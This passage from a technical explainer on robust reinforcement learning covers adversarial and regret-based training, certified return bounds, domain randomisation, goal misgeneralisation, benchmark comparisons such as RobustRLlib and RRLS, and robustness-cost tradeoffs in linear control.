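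| Car, run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The improvement is large for the ball and small for the car, where at least one of the other agents was already almost as safe. The worst-case cost critic accounts for much of the improvement. When Xu and colleagues removed the critic, the ball's cost rose from 3.8 to 17.5 on the circle task and from 1.6 to 27.6 on the run task.

However, the attacker was far from the worst possible. It was supposed to lower the reward and raise the cost, but the running car's reward rose from 760 without an attack to 900 under attack, and its cost rose by only 0.18. These results show that TCRL withstands one particular attacker, and a better one might do more damage.

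### Guarantees instead of attacks

Tests against attackers may miss the worst case, but a certificate proves that the return cannot fall below some value.

One early method, CARRL (2020), bounds each action's estimated value when the observation may be wrong by up to ε, then chooses the action with the highest lower bound. If one action has an estimated value of 10 and a range of 4 to 13, and another has an estimated value of 8 and a range of 7 to 9, CARRL picks the second.

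Other methods certify the return of a whole episode by deliberately adding random noise to the agent's observations. If the noise is large compared with the adversary's error, a false observation looks much like a true one, and the agent's behaviour can change only slightly. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and an error of size ε in the first observation, the probability of any event in the episode changes by at most

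2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, this is 0.20. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the noisy agent averages 0.9 without an attack, it averages at least 0.70 under attack. Doubling σ halves the possible loss, but the extra noise may also lower the 0.9.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend such certificates to the exponential score, in which a larger θ means more caution. They replace the set of possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to handle, which contains all distributions over episodes within a fixed distance of the undisturbed distribution. Finding the worst case over that set reduces to a search over two numbers. They estimate the necessary averages from simulated episodes and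 subtract a margin for sampling error, so the bound holds with 99% confidence.

The guarantee covers much smaller attacks than those used to test Advis. Here ε limits the total error over an episode, and Li and colleagues assume that the adversary puts all of it into the first observation. The Walker2d attackers in the Advis tests could apply an error of 0.05 to every variable at every step. Even an error of 0.05 in a single variable at each of 1,000 steps has a total size of 0.05 × √1000 ≈ 1.6, which exceeds the largest ε that Li and colleagues tested, 1.

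Even below 1, the guarantee weakens quickly. In their test on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, σ was 0.05, so the formula gives a possible change in probability of 0.68 at ε = 0.1 and 0.95 at ε = 0.2. A certificate based on it therefore guarantees little under larger errors.

To test whether cautious training improves the guarantee, Li and colleagues also trained agents with different values of θ on Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem. Cautious agents generally had higher certified returns than ordinary ones, especially for larger errors, and this held even when the certificate was for the plain average return. Too much caution reversed the effect, as on Lunar Lander, where the bound rose as θ went from 0.3 to 0.7 and fell at 0.8.

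The maintenance problem suggests why. A machine wears through levels 0 to 9, and a repair costs 2, or 5 once wear reaches level 9. The best policy repairs the machine once wear reaches some threshold, and a cautious agent sets the threshold lower. Suppose the true level is 7 and the sensor shows 6. An agent with a threshold of 7 lets the machine run, but one with a threshold of 5 still repairs it. If the threshold is too low, the agent makes so many unnecessary repairs that the guaranteed return falls as well.

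### When the reward may be wrong

The reward a designer writes down is often a rough stand-in for the real objective. In reward-robust reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its return under the worst reward function in an uncertainty set. This adversary changes only the score that a policy receives. It cannot disturb the agent's motion or falsify its observations, so a given policy visits the same states whichever reward function the adversary picks.

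Some uncertainty sets have no effect on the best policy. If a task never ends and the reward may be wrong by up to ε at every step, the adversary lowers every reward by ε. Every policy then loses ε/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor, so their ranking doesn't change. The uncertainty can change the best policy only if the adversary must choose which rewards to lower. In that case, an agent that spreads its choices over several actions loses less, as it does against the adversary implicit in an entropy bonus.

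Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many rewards in a typical uncertainty set differ without changing which policies are better. Take any function F(s) and add βF(s′) − F(s) to the reward at every step. Over an episode, the discounted additions are

(βF(s₁) − F(s₀)) + β(βF(s₂) − F(s₁)) + …

and everything cancels except −F(s₀). Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their order is unchanged.

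In an example from Liu and colleagues, two actions lead from the first state to the same second state, and each has a reward between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards affects which action is better. An adversary that searches for the worst pair with noisy gradient estimates can waste many updates raising or lowering both rewards together. The researchers therefore restrict the search to one representative of each group of equivalent rewards, such as the pair (r₁ − r₂, 0).

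They prove that this leaves the robust value unchanged if F is zero in the starting state, so that the shift −F(s₀) vanishes. This condition matters in the example, where an agent that always takes the first action has a worst case of 0, when r₁ = 0. If we replace each pair (r₁, r₂) by (r₁ − r₂, 0) and leave the rewards in the second state unchanged, the agent's worst case becomes −1. A valid replacement also has to adjust those later rewards to compensate.

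Converting every reward the adversary considers would be slow, so the practical algorithm converts only the original reward and then trains with an entropy bonus or a similar regulariser. Liu and colleagues prove that this gives the exact robust value for some uncertainty sets and a lower bound for others. They report that the algorithm reached higher returns in fewer training steps than other robust methods and lost less when the reward changed after training.

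## When does resisting disturbances prepare an agent for a changed environment?

Morimoto and Doya, like Pinto and colleagues, assume that a change in the environment acts on a robot like an extra force, so an agent that withstands all forces up to some limit should also cope with the change. A few lines of algebra are enough to test this for Morimoto and Doya's pendulum.

### A heavier pendulum as a push

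A pendulum 1 m long, with mass m, friction coefficient μ and a torque T from the agent, moves according to

mθ̈ = 9.8m sin θ − μθ̇ + T

where θ is the angle from upright, θ̇ its velocity and θ̈ its acceleration. Dividing by m gives

- for the training pendulum (m = 1, μ = 0.01): θ̈ = 9.8 sin θ − 0.01θ̇ + T
- for the test pendulum (m = 3, μ = 0.3): θ̈ = 9.8 sin θ − 0.1θ̇ + T/3

Gravity pulls harder on the heavier pendulum, but the extra mass also resists acceleration, so the gravity term stays the same. The test pendulum therefore moves exactly like the training pendulum with an added disturbance

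w = −(2/3)T − 0.09θ̇

The premise holds exactly in this case. Friction matters little. With a torque of 3 N·m and a velocity of 2 radians per second, the torque term is −2 and the friction term −0.18. The disturbance from tripling the mass opposes the agent's own action and grows with it, as if the motor had lost two-thirds of its strength. Reducing the mass to 0.5 kg has the opposite effect. The same torque accelerates the pendulum twice as fast, so w = T if we ignore friction, which makes halving the mass a larger disturbance than tripling it.

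In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) derive the same equivalence for robots with many joints. They change the simulator's parameters, move every deviation from the nominal model to one side of the equations, and get the nominal robot plus an extra torque that depends on its state. For a free-standing robot, the extra term includes forces on the torso that none of its motors supplies, so an adversary that acts only through the motors can't imitate every change of mass.

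### How strong the adversary has to be

A guarantee covers the 3 kg pendulum only if it extends to disturbances two-thirds as large as the agent's torque. If we ignore friction, a pendulum of mass m above 1 kg behaves like a 1 kg pendulum with an added disturbance, whose size relative to the agent's torque (the gain) is 1 − 1/m. In the linear balancing task, γ was 2. The small-gain theorem then applies to gains below 0.5, so the guarantee covers only masses below 2 kg. Covering 3 kg would take a γ below 1.5.

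The swing-up task penalises torque less, so the condition becomes 1 − 1/m < 0.2/γ. This gives a limit of 1.5 kg at γ = 0.6 and 2 kg at γ = 0.4, while the agents in Morimoto's thesis succeeded with masses up to 1.76 kg and 2.50 kg, respectively. The comparison is rough because the theorem applies to balancing near the top and ignores discounting, but both the theoretical and measured limits rise as γ falls.

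If the adversary's force has a hard limit, as in RARL, that limit has to be two-thirds of the agent's maximum torque, plus a little for friction, to match a 3 kg pendulum. Vinitsky and colleagues gave their adversary a quarter of the agent's strength, which on this pendulum would match a mass of at most 1.33 kg when the agent uses full torque. Training also cannot restore the strength the agent loses to the extra mass. With a maximum torque of 5 N·m, an agent can hold a 1 kg pendulum still up to 31° from upright, but a 3 kg pendulum only up to 10°.

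### Most pushes match no physical change

The pendulum's mass and friction coefficient stay fixed for a whole episode. An adversary that picks a new push 50 times a second makes 1,000 choices in 20 seconds, and almost none of the possible sequences of pushes match the effect of changing the mass or friction.

Suppose the agent's torque is limited to 5 N·m and the adversary's to 3.3 N·m, which is enough to imitate the heavy pendulum when the agent applies full torque. If the agent applies only 2 N·m, the heavy pendulum still responds in the intended direction, but at a third of the strength. The adversary can turn the same 2 N·m into a net push of 1.3 N·m the wrong way. Because the adversary can overpower gentle corrections, the agent learns to use large ones everywhere, even though gentle ones would work on the heavy pendulum. This may be why the policies that Lutter and colleagues trained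 came close to always applying full force in one direction or the other.

Morimoto and Doya's penalty on the disturbance reduces this problem. Near the upright position, their worst-case disturbance is proportional to the state, so it shrinks as the pendulum comes to rest. The disturbance from a heavier mass also shrinks as the pendulum comes to rest.

An agent could also detect a wrong mass by measuring how quickly the pendulum responds to a known torque, and then adjust its behaviour. Training against an adversary gives it little reason to do so, because the next push need not resemble the last.

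### Changes that no bounded force can imitate

If the task changes to holding the pendulum 30° from upright, the equation of motion stays the same, so the equivalent disturbance is zero. The robust agent still fails, because it continues to drive the pendulum to the top.

A sensor whose sign flips can be modeled as a disturbance. For the leaning body, dx/dt = x + u, reversing the sensor turns every correction u into −u, so w = −2u. This error has a gain of 2, as a delay in the control loop does, and no design for this system can cover a gain that large. In fact, no fixed controller u = −Kx can handle both cases, because the normal sensor requires K above 1 and the reversed one requires K below −1.

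Agents that learn from images also face changes in appearance. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered the whole picture in Atari games, for example by changing its brightness or rotating it slightly. In the game BankHeist, an agent lost nearly its entire score when the picture was rotated by 1.4°. Agents trained to withstand the worst small changes to the pixels were more vulnerable to several of these alterations than ordinarily trained agents. Even a rotation that a person would barely notice changes many pixels by more than the limit used in training.

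Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, moved objects instead. Their agents played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. Each test began with up to three small changes, such as an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The table shows average scores over six kitchens. RADIAL is a robust method that protects against small errors in the observation.

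| Training | Usual start | Random changes | Changes chosen to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting states | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Wang and Liu's method | 418 | 249 | 164 |

RADIAL lost a third of the usual score and gained little under the changes. Training from varied starts helped far more and barely reduced the usual score. However, this training included placements that the attack had found earlier, so the agents had practised for something close to the test. Wang and Liu's method uses the same starts, but first trains the agent by imitation to act in the changed kitchens much as it did in the original ones. Without this step, an agent disabled by the changes might never earn a reward to learn from.

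### Varying the simulator itself

Domain randomisation varies the environment's physical parameters directly instead of applying disturbance forces. It draws parameters such as mass and friction at random at the start of each training episode, and the agent maximises its average return over the draws. The parameters stay fixed for the whole episode, so every disturbance the agent meets is one that some physical change would produce. A policy with memory can also infer the current parameters.

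An average can hide rare failures. Suppose a policy returns 3,500 in nine simulators and 500 in a tenth, so that its average is 3,200. A policy that returns 3,100 in all ten has a lower average, even though it never fails. EPOpt, by Rajeswaran and colleagues, prefers the second policy because it trains on the worst fraction q of outcomes:

1. Draw 240 simulators and run one episode in each.
2. Rank the episodes by return and keep the lowest fraction q.
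3. Update the policy with TRPO, using only those episodes.

With q = 0.1, each update uses 24 episodes and discards 216. Training can't start this way, because TRPO learns by making successful episodes more likely, and early in training the worst episodes contain no successes. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the episodes for the first 100 updates and only the worst fraction for the next 100.

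The simulated hopper was trained with varying torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, then tested over a grid of these parameters.

| Training | Mean return | Median | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1710 | 1323 | 414 |
| Random simulators, all episodes | 3224 | 3461 | 1354 |
| Worst half | 3122 | 3430 | 1196 |
| Worst 20% | 3097 | 3362 | 1833 |
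| Worst 10% | 3063 | 3286 | 2848 |
| Worst 5% | 2889 | 2939 | 2633 |

Randomisation alone nearly doubled the mean. Training on the worst 10% of episodes then more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by only 5%. Training on the worst half brought no improvement, and training on the worst 5% worked slightly less well than training on the worst 10%, perhaps because it left only 12 episodes for each update.

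Rajeswaran and colleagues also fixed the torso mass at 6 during training and varied only the other three parameters. The policy still coped with a broad range of torso masses, though not as broad as when the mass had varied too. The training used no adversary that applied forces, but the result supports the idea behind the 2017 premise, that practice with some disturbances helps with others.

EPOpt can also correct its range of simulators. After each episode in the target environment, it gives more weight to the simulators that best predict what happened. In a test where the true mass and friction lay far outside the likely range, the hopper moved forward without falling after five of these episodes. After 11, EPOpt found a policy that TRPO, starting from random weights, would have needed more than 20,000 episodes to match.

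Optimising for the average and for the worst case suit different amounts of data. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare two controllers for linear systems whose parameters the designer estimates from N experiments. One minimises the average cost over the plausible parameters, and the other minimises the largest gap between its own cost and the lowest achievable cost. For both, the excess cost eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the bound for the worst-case controller is larger because it treats every parameter as if it mattered as much as the most sensitive one. If estimation errors in two parameters contribute 10 and 1 to the excess cost, the ratio of the worst-case controller's bound to the average-case controller's is 20 to 11.

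With little data, the worst-case controller has the advantage because it can stabilise the system from a much cruder estimate. Fujinami and colleagues prove only upper bounds on the excess cost, which can't establish that the worst-case method is less efficient with plentiful data. They conjecture that it is, and their simulations support this.

A designer can vary only what the simulator exposes. Cha and colleagues point out that many simulators use simplified motors and offer no setting for effects such as springiness in the gears. They replaced the random parameters with a small neural network that converts the robot's state into extra torques, and drew its weights at random for each episode. The network is never trained, so it isn't an adversary. They made it output zero for zero input because they assumed the simulator is most accurate when the robot is at rest. Like a change of mass,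 the network therefore doesn't push hard on a motionless robot.

In a simulated test, researchers added springs to the joints of a humanoid with a target walking speed of 0.8 m/s. Agents trained with random networks averaged 0.36 m/s, while those trained with random forces managed 0.06 m/s and those trained with domain randomisation made no progress. The domain-randomised agents were partly behind before the springs were added, having reached only 0.42 m/s on the unmodified robot.

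Varying the simulator during training isn't always worthwhile. In experiments with a four-legged Laikago robot, *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) found that policies trained without this variation could transfer to the real robot, and that with some design choices, policies failed to transfer even when trained with it.

### Why paying for failure leads to impossible tasks

Randomly generated environments rarely pose a structured challenge. A program that scatters walls randomly over a grid, for example, will almost never build a maze with long corridors. An adversary could learn to build one, but researchers must choose its reward carefully.

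An adversary rewarded with the negative of the agent's return, like the one that blocked the motorway lane in Huang and colleagues' work, gets more reward from a task that no agent can do than from one where the agent scores 20 out of a possible 80. The agent learns nothing from the impossible task, so the adversary has no reason to change it. If the adversary is instead rewarded with regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score, it gets 60 from the second task and 0 from the impossible one. Once the agent masters the second task, the regret there falls and the adversary has to find another weakness.

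Forces within a modest limit usually leave the task possible, so the choice of reward matters most when the adversary can place walls.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate regret without knowing the best achievable return. Their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the antagonist, on the same tasks:

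1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and up to 50 walls on a grid of 13 by 13 squares.
2. The agent and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The regret is the antagonist's best return minus the agent's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise the regret, and the agent learns to lower it.

Both agents score zero in a maze with no route to the goal, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. The reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken)/(steps allowed), which also leads the adversary to build mazes just beyond the agent's ability. If the agent fails two mazes that the antagonist solves in 50 and 150 of 250 steps, the regrets are 0.82 and 0.46. The adversary earns more from the maze that takes fewer steps to solve, so the difficulty rises gradually.

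Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes designed by hand, with ten attempts for each of five seeds. On a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained against an adversary that was rewarded when they failed and 0% for agents trained with domain randomisation. On another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts (nine of 50), and the other agents never did. The researchers had chosen their settings using a different labyrinth and maze, so the test mazes were somewhat less unfamiliar than they seem.

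They also trained a hopper against an adversary whose torque limit rose from a tenth of the agent's strength to its full strength. Once the limit reached full strength, the adversary rewarded for the agent's failure drove the agent's return to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED agent kept learning and did better when its mass and friction changed. Its advantage probably came from keeping the task possible, because the adversary saw only the time step and so could not have imitated a heavier body, which would require forces that depend on what the agent does.

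### What minimising regret guarantees

Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist together play a best response to the agent, the agent's policy minimises worst-case regret. They also prove that minimising regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that success and failure differ clearly in reward.

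Two of their examples show how the other objectives can miss it. In the first, one policy earns 100 in one environment and −1 in another, while the only other policy earns 0 in both. Maximising the worst-case return selects the second policy, which never succeeds. In the second example, a safe policy earns 75 in each of five environments, and five risky policies each earn 100 in four of them and 0 in the fifth. The risky policies average 80, so domain randomisation selects one that sometimes fails. The safe policy's maximum regret is 25, compared with 100 for each risky policy.

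This argument holds only for deterministic policies. An agent that picks one of the five risky policies at random has an expected return of 80 in every environment, which lowers its expected regret to 20. This is lower than the safe policy's regret, although the agent fails a fifth of the time.

In practice, the estimate of regret is the weak point, because a solvable maze looks impossible if the antagonist can't solve it either. Training can fail to start for the same reason. When Dennis and colleagues let the adversary fill the grid square by square, its first random mazes were probably mostly impossible, and the agents ended up solving mazes with paths of about 2 steps instead of 15.

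Later methods often drop the antagonist and instead generate levels at random, estimate the regret on each from the agent's own results, and replay those where it is highest. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) made PAIRED perform comparably through changes such as a larger entropy bonus for the adversary and both agents. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing regret estimates still miss hard levels, especially in large environments, and propose one that finds them more reliably. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead chooses levels the agent solves only some of the time, which requires no estimate of the best return.

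### When the agent learns the wrong goal

An adversary that chooses environments can also reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal, which pushing the agent's body would never show. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

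If the cheese is in the corner in all but 1% of training levels, and success gives a return of at most 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so domain randomisation hardly penalises the mistake. But the mouse's regret can be close to 1 in a level with the cheese elsewhere, so an adversary that seeks regret will keep choosing such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy with nearly the lowest worst-case regret can't lose much by pursuing the wrong goal in any level the adversary could have chosen. Maximising the worst-case return gives no such protection if every agent gets a low return in some levels.

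In their experiments, domain randomisation taught the mouse to seek the cheese only when the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of levels. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower rates. The strongest version edited promising levels and used the exact maximum return, which a program computed for each maze. It did well in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the right goal from the wrong one.

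The same editing method did worse than domain randomisation in the most complex environment when it had to estimate the best possible return from the mouse's experience. In that environment the mouse collected keys to open chests, and it learned to hoard keys. Chests were scarce in the levels that would have exposed this mistake, so the mouse rarely achieved a high return there by chance, and the method underestimated how far the mouse fell short of the best return.

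The adversary also has to be able to reach the revealing levels. When the starting set contained none, editing helped only if the edits could move the cheese away from the corner. The reward has to be correct in those levels too, and the designer may not have considered such rare cases when writing it.

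## How much robustness do these methods deliver, and at what cost?

Comparisons of robust methods usually come from researchers who proposed one of the methods, and each group picks its own tasks and disturbances. Benchmarks reduce this problem by testing many methods in the same way. The broadest benchmark is RobustRLlib, a library that Chen and colleagues released in October 2026. It includes 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones.

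### Twenty algorithms on one set of tests

The main comparison covers 20 of these algorithms on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. It has 220 altered settings, half for online algorithms, which learn by acting in a simulator, and half for offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds, froze the policies, and ran 20 episodes in every setting. Two smaller tests bring the total to 273 settings.

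Returns are rescaled so that tasks can be averaged. On Hopper, a random policy's return of −20 counts as 0 and an expert's 3,234 counts as 100. The settings fall into four levels of severity. For the simulated hopper, walker and cheetah, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%.

Robust methods scored higher on average at every severity level, but their lead fell from 10.3 points at the mildest to 5.1 at the most severe, while both groups' scores dropped. On Hopper's scale, those leads equal about 335 and about 166 units of return.

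The levels measure distance from the normal setting, so a higher level isn't necessarily harder. On a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the third level cuts motor strength to a tenth and the fourth doubles it. Part of the gap between the two groups may also come from their different shares of online algorithms, which make up six of the 14 robust methods and two of the six standard ones.

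### How much comes from the underlying learner

A robust method usually builds on an existing algorithm, such as PPO or SAC, that may already be strong. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated two gains for each family of methods, one over its own base algorithms and one over the average of all six standard methods. The brackets show 95% intervals.

| Family | Gain over own base | Gain over all standard methods |
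|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | 5.5 [2.8, 8.3] | 9.5 |
| Online, perturbs the simulator | 6.6 [3.8, 9.6] | 9.6 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 3.8 [0.8, 6.4] | 2.9 |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 [−2.7, 2.1] | 7.6 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 2.5 [−0.3, 4.9] | 9.8 |

The last family has the largest gain over the standard methods, at 9.8 points. All three of its members build on IQL, an offline algorithm with no robust design, and they gain only 2.5 points over IQL itself. IQL alone therefore scored 7.3 points above the standard average, which accounts for most of the family's apparent robustness.

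RARL and domain randomisation both belong to the second family. Chen and colleagues chart each method's score but tabulate gains only by family, and the 6.6 figure averages RARL on PPO with domain randomisation on SAC. They also ran RARL on TRPO, the combination closest to the original RARL, but they did not run TRPO alone, so that version has no baseline. Ranking RARL against domain randomisation is also difficult because SAC and similar algorithms generally did better on the walking and running tasks, while PPO and similar algorithms did better on a maze and a car race.

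The measured benefit of randomisation can depend on which base algorithm a benchmark uses. *SmallSatSim* (2026) compares PPO and SAC on simulated robots in microgravity, with and without random variation in thrusters and outside forces during training. With equal amounts of data, PPO succeeded in every test episode either way, while randomisation raised SAC's success rate under combined disturbances from 88.0% to 96.6%.

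No algorithm seems to consistently benefit from randomisation. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) tested PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, under four widths of randomisation. All three could benefit from it, but wider ranges lowered performance for several combinations of algorithm and task.

### Which disturbances each method withstands

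Chen and colleagues tested online and offline methods on Hopper in the same 22 settings to separate the kinds of disturbance. The settings include sensor noise, motors at 80% of normal strength, a 60 N shove to the torso, and delays of up to 16 milliseconds.

Among online methods, domain randomisation with SAC did best under changed dynamics and delays. (Chen and colleagues call this method DR-SAC, but the paper *DR-SAC* uses the name for a different method, distributionally robust soft actor-critic.) ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that falsifies observations, did best under false observations and altered actions. Each of these two methods was designed for only one of the two disturbances on which it did best. Among offline methods, the best one depended on the type of disturbance, and a method's stated purpose did not reliably predict where it did best.

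These rankings don't isolate the benefit of an adversary. ATLA-SA also has a 100-step memory and a penalty for reacting to small changes in observation, and it trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for PPO. Domain randomisation had an advantage in the main comparison because its training on the walking and running robots varied gravity, body shape and motor strength, the same three properties that the tests changed. However, its training range was only ±10%, and the most severe tests went four times as far.

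Combined disturbances were much harder. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online robust method, ATLA-SA on PPO, and the strongest offline one, RORL, under several changes at once. On Hopper they varied friction, mass and motor strength, added noise and shoves, and delayed each action by one or two control steps. On a task where an arm pushes an object, they changed the physics, sensing and timing, and moved the goal by 25 cm. Both methods fell below half their undisturbed score on both tasks.

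Changed dynamics lowered scores the most on each task. Delays alone cut the hopper's score by about two-thirds, since a late correction can make a balancing robot fall. Moving the goal cut the pushing arm's score by a quarter. Some of the ranges were extreme, with joint damping on the arm up to 1,800 times its normal value, so a policy that had never trained on such changes was unlikely to perform well.

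### Adversaries and randomisation on the same learner

An earlier benchmark, *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), avoids the problem of different base algorithms by building every method on TD3, with the same network sizes, 5 million training steps and ten seeds. It tests each policy over a grid of three physical properties, such as friction, torso mass and thigh mass, and records the lowest and the average return.

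The tests also covered M2TD3, which, like RARL, trains an adversary. M2TD3's adversary sets physical properties such as mass and friction within the tested range, and the critic receives those properties as input. The table gives the worst case first and the average second.

| Task | TD3 alone | RARL | Domain randomisation | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 / 2,600 | 960 / 4,651 | 20 / 7,501 | 2,323 / 5,577 |
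| HalfCheetah | −546 / 2,351 | −212 / 207 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 2,032 / 4,001 |
| Hopper | 69 / 733 | 170 / 276 | 245 / 1,688 | 274 / 1,193 |
| Walker | 114 / 2,965 | 360 / 2,493 | 1,318 / 4,611 | 2,214 / 4,311 |
| HumanoidStandup | 64,577 / 100,533 | 67,822 / 104,765 | 64,887 / 110,940 | 71,901 / 109,598 |

RARL had a better worst case than TD3 on all five tasks, but a lower average on three of them. On HalfCheetah the average fell by more than 90%. Domain randomisation beat RARL's average everywhere and its worst case on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. (The paper's discussion has RARL ahead on those three, but its scores show the reverse.)

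M2TD3 had the best worst case on four tasks. The clearest difference was on Ant, where its worst case was 2,323, compared with 20 for domain randomisation, though its average was 26% lower. On Hopper and HumanoidStandup, the gap between these two methods was well within the variation between seeds. M2TD3's results are consistent with the algebra for the heavier pendulum, in which most sequences of pushes matched no physical change. An adversary that can only change physical properties never trains the agent against such pushes.

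Zouitine and colleagues also tested the blending adversary of Tessler and colleagues, which mixes its own action into the agent's. Agents trained against it had lower worst-case performance than plain TD3 on every task. Nie and colleagues likewise found, when they reran the approach, that it did far worse than Tessler and colleagues had reported.

### Choosing the test

On Hopper, even the best worst-case return in the RRLS table, 274, is less than a tenth of an expert's return in the normal environment. The grid includes friction at a tenth of its normal value and very light body parts, and some of those combinations may leave no good way to hop. If a test includes an impossible environment, the worst-case return doesn't separate good policies from bad ones. A policy that returns 3,000 in nine environments and 0 in an impossible one has the same worst-case return as a policy that returns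 500 in the nine and 0 in the impossible one. A low percentile of the returns or the regret would separate them.

Results also depend on whether the agent encounters the disturbance during training. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks in which a disturbance can affect observations, rewards, actions or the environment, either in both training and testing or only in testing. Random noise in HalfCheetah's observations or actions quickly lowered PPO's return, and lowered it more when the noise was absent from training.

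For the robust algorithms, however, Gu, Shi and colleagues reported only tests with the disturbance present throughout. Such tests measure how well a method learns in a disturbed environment, but provide little evidence of whether it can handle a change it has never encountered. On two robot-arm tasks, a method called RSC learned more steadily than ATLA. In one of them, the distance to a door and the height of its handle changed together, a coincidental pattern of the kind RSC is designed to ignore. Two of the benchmark's researchers, Laixi Shi and Yuejie Chi, had also helped develop RSC, so the comparison was not fully independent.

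The same benchmark used a large language model as an adversary. Given the task description, current state and reward, the model produced false observations for a PPO agent controlling Ant. These lowered the return more than uniform random noise in the same range did, so the score again depended on the attacker. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes both RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as young libraries with limited adoption.

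A policy can also earn a high return while behaving dangerously. Chen and colleagues used five PPO-based methods to train policies for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and a robot arm that opens a drawer. On the humanoid, the two policies with the highest returns under changed physics survived only about a quarter of their 20-second walks when their actions were delayed by 20 to 80 milliseconds. On the drawer task, domain randomisation matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR, which also trains with random physics but penalises actions whose safety is uncertain. However, SPiDR kept joint strain within a set limit in 84% of episodes, while domain randomisation never did.

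The drawer result shows that success and safety need to be measured separately. It is weaker evidence about randomisation, because SPiDR was trained with the limit on joint strain and the randomised agent was not.

### What robustness costs when the model is right

For linear systems, it is possible to calculate how much performance a robust controller gives up when there is nothing to resist. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, studied the system

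x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t + d_t

where w is random noise and d is an adversary's push, with a limit on its average energy. They proved that the best controller for this mixture is an H∞ controller at some attenuation level γ, which depends on both the noise and the adversary's limit.

They then removed the adversary and compared the robust controller's gain K with the ordinary controller's gain K*. The robust controller's extra cost is

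Tr[ Σ (K − K*)ᵀ (R + BᵀP*B) (K − K*) ]

Here Σ describes how widely the state varies under the robust controller, R is the weight on effort, P* is the ordinary Riccati solution, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one variable, the expression is a positive number times (K − K*)². The difference is squared because the cost curve is flat at its minimum, K*.

When γ is large, the worst-case disturbance and the shift it causes in the controller's gain are both roughly proportional to 1/γ². The extra cost grows with the square of that shift, so it is roughly proportional to 1/γ⁴. Lee and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds that both shrink at this rate, so doubling γ cuts the extra cost to about a sixteenth.

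The leaning body shows the same pattern. A controller with gain K has a cost (K − 2.41)²/(2(K − 1)) higher than that of the ordinary controller, whose gain is 2.41. The table compares this increase with the reduction in the H∞ norm.

| Design level γ | Extra cost with no adversary | Reduction in H∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 4% |
| 2 | 5% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 26% |
| 1.1 | 173% | 41% |

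Small changes to the ordinary controller add robustness with very little increase in cost, because the norm falls in proportion to the change in gain while the cost rises with the square of that change. Near the lowest feasible γ, even a little more robustness raises the cost sharply. A designer who expects the model to be roughly right can therefore reasonably use a mild adversary, but needs a strong reason to use an extreme one.

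Robustness also reduces performance more when the controller can't move the system easily. If the motor of the leaning body has half its normal strength, so that dx/dt = x + 0.5u + w, designing for γ = 4 adds 5.9% to the cost, compared with 0.25% at full strength. Lee and colleagues found the same effect in a system with a position and a velocity, where the controller acts only on the velocity. The less the velocity affected the position, the more performance the robust controller lost. Their lower bound on this loss is also higher for systems that disturbances can easily move under the ordinary controller.

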